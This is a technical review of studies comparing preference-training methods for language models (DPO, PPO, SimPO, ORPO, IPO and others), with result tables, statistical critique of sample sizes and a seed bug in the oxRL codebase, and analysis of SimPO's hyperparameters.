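In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, although the best-known chatbots relied on PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) traced much of PPO's poor academic record to its implementation. Xu, Fu and colleagues started with DeepSpeed-Chat's PPO implementation and a batch size of 64, then normalized the advantages, increased the batch size, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of keeping it frozen.

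The chat scores below come from a reward model that was not used in training. The programming scores are the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| | Chat | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + normalized advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
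| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| DPO on the model's own answers | 0.678 | 34.2% |

On programming, DPO beats the first version of PPO by 16 points but loses to the last version by 10. On chat, even the weakest version of PPO beats DPO, so the three features didn't decide the ranking there.

Xu and colleagues found that DPO was sensitive to its data and starting model. On a dataset about safe answers, DPO gave safe responses 55% of the time when it started from a general instruction-following model. That rose to 72% after extra SFT on safe answers, and to 96% when they also removed pairs whose two answers had the same safety label. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra SFT or the filtering.

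Xu and colleagues also describe a difference between DPO and PPO that no software fix would remove. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and answer C a probability of 0, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as B's probability is zero, even if the policy gives A only 0.1 and C 0.9. PPO's KL penalty would be infinite if the policy gave C any probability. Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but in a small experiment DPO still raised the probability of some answers that the preference data didn't cover.

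Two months later, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compared the two methods on five preference datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model. PPO's average score was higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (mean 0.7). If the methods were equally good and the five results independent, PPO would win all five only 1 time in 32. The differences were larger on some skills, with PPO 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

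The choice of data mattered much more. With DPO held fixed, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, though the lowest score was in large part due to that dataset making safety worse.

Both studies used models from the Llama 1 and 2 generations, so their exact margins are now mostly of historical interest. Later comparisons have focused on the many variants of DPO.

### Eight losses under one protocol

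*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these losses. In the table, r is an answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, a is the policy's average log-probability per token, and o = log( e^a / (1 − e^a) ) is the corresponding log-odds. As before, w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one.

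| Method | Loss for one preference pair | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ( β(r_w − r_l) ) | pairwise |
| IPO | ( r_w − r_l − 1/(2β) )² | pairwise |
| SimPO | −log σ( β(a_w − a_l) − γ ) | pairwise |
| ORPO | −log σ( β(o_w − o_l) ) | pairwise |
| ASFT | −log σ(β·o_w) − log σ(−β·o_l) | pointwise |
| APO-Zero | −σ(β·r_w) + σ(β·r_l) | pointwise |
| NCA | −log σ(β·r_w) − ½ log σ(−β·r_w) − ½ log σ(−β·r_l) | pointwise |
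| Cal-DPO | −log σ(r_w − r_l) + (r_w − 1/(2β))² + (r_l + 1/(2β))² | pointwise |

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss also pushes each score toward its own target. DPO keeps widening the gap, while IPO pushes it toward a fixed size. KTO, another common variant, doesn't need pairs and can learn from single answers that people marked as good or bad.

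ORPO and ASFT originally had no β and trained a base model on the SFT and preference losses together. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT loss into a separate stage, as in DPO, and added the β shown in the table.

The separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8 to 24.1 with Llama 3.1 8B. DPO scored 23.4, so ORPO in its original form would have lost by almost 9 points, apparently because of its training schedule. In a second setup, tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

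### What survived the tuning

For most methods, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. The best β depended heavily on the loss and the task. For DPO, it was 0.003 with the 8-billion-parameter chat model and 0.1 with a Qwen model of similar size on mathematics. For SimPO, the best values on the same two tasks were 1 and 20. Using the same β for every method would therefore put some at a serious disadvantage.

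After tuning, most of the differences disappeared. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. With 500 test posts, a score near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among the top seven are too small to rank them on this test.

One difference, between pairwise and pointwise methods, remained with larger models and harder prompts. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3. There are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight, so if the type of method made no difference, the chance that the four predicted to win would all score highest is 1 in 70, or 0.014. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B and, on mathematics, with a 14B Qwen model. It was less clear with a 3B Llama model.

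Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses make large, unhelpful updates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. DPO raises the first score and lowers the second with equal weight, σ(−2) = 0.12. ASFT raises the first with a weight of only σ(−3) = 0.05 and lowers the second with a weight of σ(1) = 0.73, so it mostly lowers the scores for that prompt overall. Experiments on small artificial problems support this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

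### Seventeen algorithms at Google

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a broader comparison with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, trying three values for each of three hyperparameters per algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model. These are some of the win rates:

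| | Summaries | Helpful and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several answers | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The test had 200 prompts, so the difference between two win rates near 69% has a margin of about ±9 points. The top five methods on summaries are too close to rank. PPO scored 11 points below DPO, which is slightly more than the margin, and IPO's drop on the chat task is much larger.

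The judge was also unreliable, with an estimated accuracy of 70%. If its errors were random, a model that truly won a share p of comparisons would appear to win

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 · p

Even a model that always gave the better answer would then score only 70%, and a true gap of 10 points would measure as only 4. GRPO's 75% is above this limit, so either chance raised its score or the judge's errors favoured its style.

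Most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, 0.0000001, so the best rate may have been lower. The study also used an unusual version of DPO, which trained on answers that the policy generated during training. Its best setting for summaries had a β of zero. In the standard formula, a β of zero fixes the loss at ln 2 and the model learns nothing, so the symbol must mean something else in Google's code.

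### Twenty losses in oxRL

The most ambitious attempt at a controlled comparison uses oxRL, a codebase with 51 algorithms where adding a method requires writing only its loss function. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs in oxRL with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li trained and tested the models on GSM8K math problems and built the preference pairs from the models' own answers. The experiments therefore use preference losses but don't measure whether people prefer the trained models' answers.

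In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately with DPO and each of 19 alternatives, using five seeds per method. The table shows some of the accuracies. The p-value is the probability of seeing an accuracy gap at least as large as the observed one if the method were no different from DPO.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Gap to DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
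| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Nineteen tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would probably produce at least one false positive, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it performed worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function makes very little difference, about 1 point, and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO.

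### What five seeds can detect

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as DPO did, the difference between their five-run averages has a standard error of

2.27 × √(2/5) = 1.44 points

With so few runs, an observed difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6.2 points, to give a p-value below 0.0026. A real difference would have to be nearly 8 points for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but by this calculation the chance is about 1%.

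ORPO's lead over DPO does not pass the strict threshold, but without the correction for multiple tests, its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points. ORPO could be substantially better than DPO on this task, or its lead could be a chance result among 19 comparisons.

After fixing a problem with the random seeds, Li retrained five of the methods with three seeds each. IPO scored between 52.0 and 52.5, and DPO between 48.2 and 49.6. IPO's lead of about 3 points is close to its 2.6-point lead in the larger experiment, so the difference is probably real, at least for this model and this β.

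### A sampler that ignored the seed

Three DPO runs with different seeds each scored exactly 51.18% because oxRL shuffled the data into the same order every time. PyTorch's DistributedSampler orders the training examples and divides them among GPUs. It has its own seed, which is 0 unless the program sets another. oxRL never passed the run's seed to the sampler, and nothing else in the DPO runs was random.

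The bug was in oxRL, whose users reasonably expected a new seed to change the order of the data. Li calls it a bug in DistributedSampler, but a fixed default seed is a legitimate choice.

The repaired runs show how much depended on that one order:

| | Fixed order | Mean of three real seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | −0.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | −0.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | −0.6 |
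| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | −2.1 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | −4.8 |

The ranking stayed the same, but DPO's lead over SimPO grew from 7.7 to 10.4 points. The bug affected all five methods, but it inflated some of their scores more than others.

It also casts doubt on the experiment with 20 losses. Li reports that 12 of the 20 gave exactly the same final loss value with all five seeds. If the sampler made these runs identical, their accuracies should be identical too, but the standard deviation in accuracy is at least 0.6 points for every loss. Even if the 12 were the losses with the smallest standard deviations, those would go up to 2.4 points.

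The evaluation noise described earlier is far too small to explain this. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so if 5% of the grades flipped at random between two evaluations of the same model, single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A standard deviation of 2.3 points would require more than 100% of the grades to flip.

Li doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the losses came from runs before the repair and the accuracies from runs after it. Or the loss may have reached zero to the precision of the log, so that the log showed the same loss for different models. The discrepancy matters because the p-values assume five independent runs per method. If the weights were identical, there was only one run, and the spread came from some unknown fault in the evaluation.

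### SimPO with a β of 0.1

SimPO's hyperparameters are another possible cause of its large deficit. Li says the 20 losses used their published default hyperparameters, but lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues, who introduced the method, recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

Let d be the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. SimPO's loss is −log σ(β·d − γ), and a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(γ − β·d). The table keeps γ at 0.5 and changes only β:

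| d | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 2 | Weight, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 2.58 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With a β of 2, the loss concentrates on pairs in the wrong order and gives almost no weight to pairs that are already far apart. With a β of 0.1, it weights all pairs almost equally. To reach the target margin, d must equal γ/β, which is 0.25 when β is 2 and 5 when β is 0.1. At a d of 5, the typical token of the preferred answer is e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the typical token of the rejected one. No sensible model would reach that gap, so training keeps pushing the two answers apart, and SimPO has no reference model to limit this.

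The gradient is also 20 times smaller when d is zero, because β multiplies it. Adam largely cancels this difference, so the more serious effect is probably that easy pairs keep contributing to the gradient.

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics experiments with 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, SimPO did best with a β of 20. They tried ratios of γ to β up to 1, whereas Li used a ratio of 5. Their models were larger and their data different, so these results don't prove that a higher β would have made SimPO work well at 1.5 billion parameters. But Li tested SimPO with settings that its developers wouldn't recommend.

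### The reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li also reports that the ranking reversed with model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, with the same β. This result depends on how strictly the program grades answers. The strict grader requires the answer in a specified format, while the lenient one looks for a number anywhere in the response.

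| | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under lenient grading, SimPO falls from first place to fourth and DPO leads. SimPO seems to have learned the format well, but its reasoning wasn't clearly better than the other methods'. Oddly, SimPO scored lower under lenient grading than under strict grading. The model may have kept writing after its answer, so that the lenient grader picked up a later number.

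SFT falls from first to last under both graders, but the training method changed along with model size. The smaller models had all their weights trained, while the 7-billion-parameter model used LoRA. Its learning rate was 0.000001, a tenth of what Hugging Face suggests for DPO with adapters. At that rate SFT improved the model by only 0.6 points, so the model may have learned very little. The 7-billion-parameter runs were also done before the seed repair, so each score effectively comes from a single run.

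To separate the effect of model size from that of LoRA, Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA and with full training, and found almost no difference. Two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04 for SFT and 6.90 for SimPO, match the original full-training scores to the second decimal. This could be a coincidence, or the LoRA setting may not have taken effect, which should be checked. The model is also a strange control because its strict scores mostly measured formatting. Before training, it scored 10.7% under strict grading and 62.9% under lenient grading.

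Li's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size on rankings, but such an effect is still plausible because Gorbatovski and colleagues also saw clearer differences in larger models.

### SimPO against DPO

The results for SimPO and DPO look contradictory when set side by side:

| | Test | SimPO | DPO | SimPO's β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B base | Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 15.9 | 2.0–2.5 |
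| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B base | Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 10.4 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 21.5 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 91.6 | 91.2 | 0.5 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | GSM8K, five seeds | 38.2 | 49.8 | 0.1 |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, lenient | 81.0 | 85.0 | 0.1 |

Li used smaller models or adapters, a mathematics test instead of chat, self-generated pairs and a β at least 20 times lower than SimPO's developers advise. Any of these differences could have reversed the result, so it doesn't refute the published gains.

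The first and third rows make a better comparison because both experiments used 8-billion-parameter base models from the Llama 3 family, SFT on UltraChat, and preference training on UltraFeedback. SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points in the original paper. In the later one, SimPO scored 1.9 points lower and DPO scored 3.1 points higher, which reduced the lead to 2.5 points, within the margin of error.

DPO most likely improved because the search settled on a β of 0.003, though the newer base model, the decoding settings or the code may also have contributed. SimPO had a narrower search, with one learning rate for all values of β, and still scored slightly higher than DPO. It was again the best of the eight methods on Arena-Hard with Mistral 7B. SimPO therefore seems to have a small advantage on this kind of test, but it is probably smaller than the 7.5 points.

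There is little disagreement about the other variants. Meng and colleagues tuned eight existing methods, including DPO, and found that many had no advantage over DPO. With Llama 3 Instruct, R-DPO was the only one of the other seven to beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate.

Their tests of SimPO's parts also show that a small change to a loss can matter. With the Mistral base model, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 21.5. Removing the margin γ lowered it to 16.8, and removing the division by answer length lowered it to 11.9, below DPO's 15.1. Both changes had larger effects than the 1 point Li attributes to loss functions in general.

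### Tuning, data, scale and code

The single-codebase studies allow only a rough comparison of the sizes of different influences, because the tests differ and the effects can't be added together.

| What the researchers changed | Method or comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset, worst to best of 14 | DPO | 9.5 points, average of benchmarks |
| Separate SFT stage | ORPO | 9.3 points, AlpacaEval 2 |
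| Tuned β instead of 1 | ASFT | 8.3 points, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Normalized advantages | PPO | 20.1 points, APPS |
| Fixed data order instead of three seeds | SimPO | 4.8 points, GSM8K |
| Model size and LoRA together | DPO against SFT | from 5.3 points behind to 7.4 ahead, GSM8K |
| PPO instead of DPO | | 0.7 points, average of benchmarks |
| Pairwise instead of pointwise loss | four methods against four | 4.9 points, Arena-Hard |

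Data and tuning can each change a score by more than most published gaps between DPO variants. The two rows on PPO are consistent because the 20-point gain came from fixing a version that had fallen far below its SFT model, while the 0.7-point difference is between two working methods.

The effect of code is the hardest to estimate. Normalizing advantages is an implementation choice in the sense used earlier, and the data order in oxRL was a bug, so both count as code effects. But comparisons within a single codebase can't measure the differences between codebases, and none of these studies ran the same method with the same settings in two codebases. When a published improvement shrinks in a shared codebase, as SimPO's did, better tuning of the baseline could fully explain the change.

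### Bugs in a shared codebase

A shared codebase prevents faults like the DeepSpeed bug from weakening only the baselines, but a bug in shared code can still affect some methods more than others. The sampler bug in oxRL shifted SimPO's score by 4.8 points and IPO's by 0.2. Errors in the reference log-probabilities, or the extra token from the updated Llama 3 tokenizer, could affect methods just as unevenly.

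A codebase with 51 algorithms needs 51 loss functions, and a mistake in one of them looks like a weakness of the method. CISPO, the loss from MiniMax that performed well in the large experiments by Khatri and colleagues, scored 0.15% and 5.23% in oxRL, far below the untrained models. The program clipped 73–85% of the ratios, and its KL divergence was not a valid number. A bug or an unsuitable setting would explain these results much better than a bad algorithm would.

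Other failures are harder to recognize from accuracy alone. In oxRL, Cal-DPO's loss ended between 10 and 45, and the loss of another variant, SPPO, rose to 84. Yet both models scored more than 52% on GSM8K, slightly above DPO.
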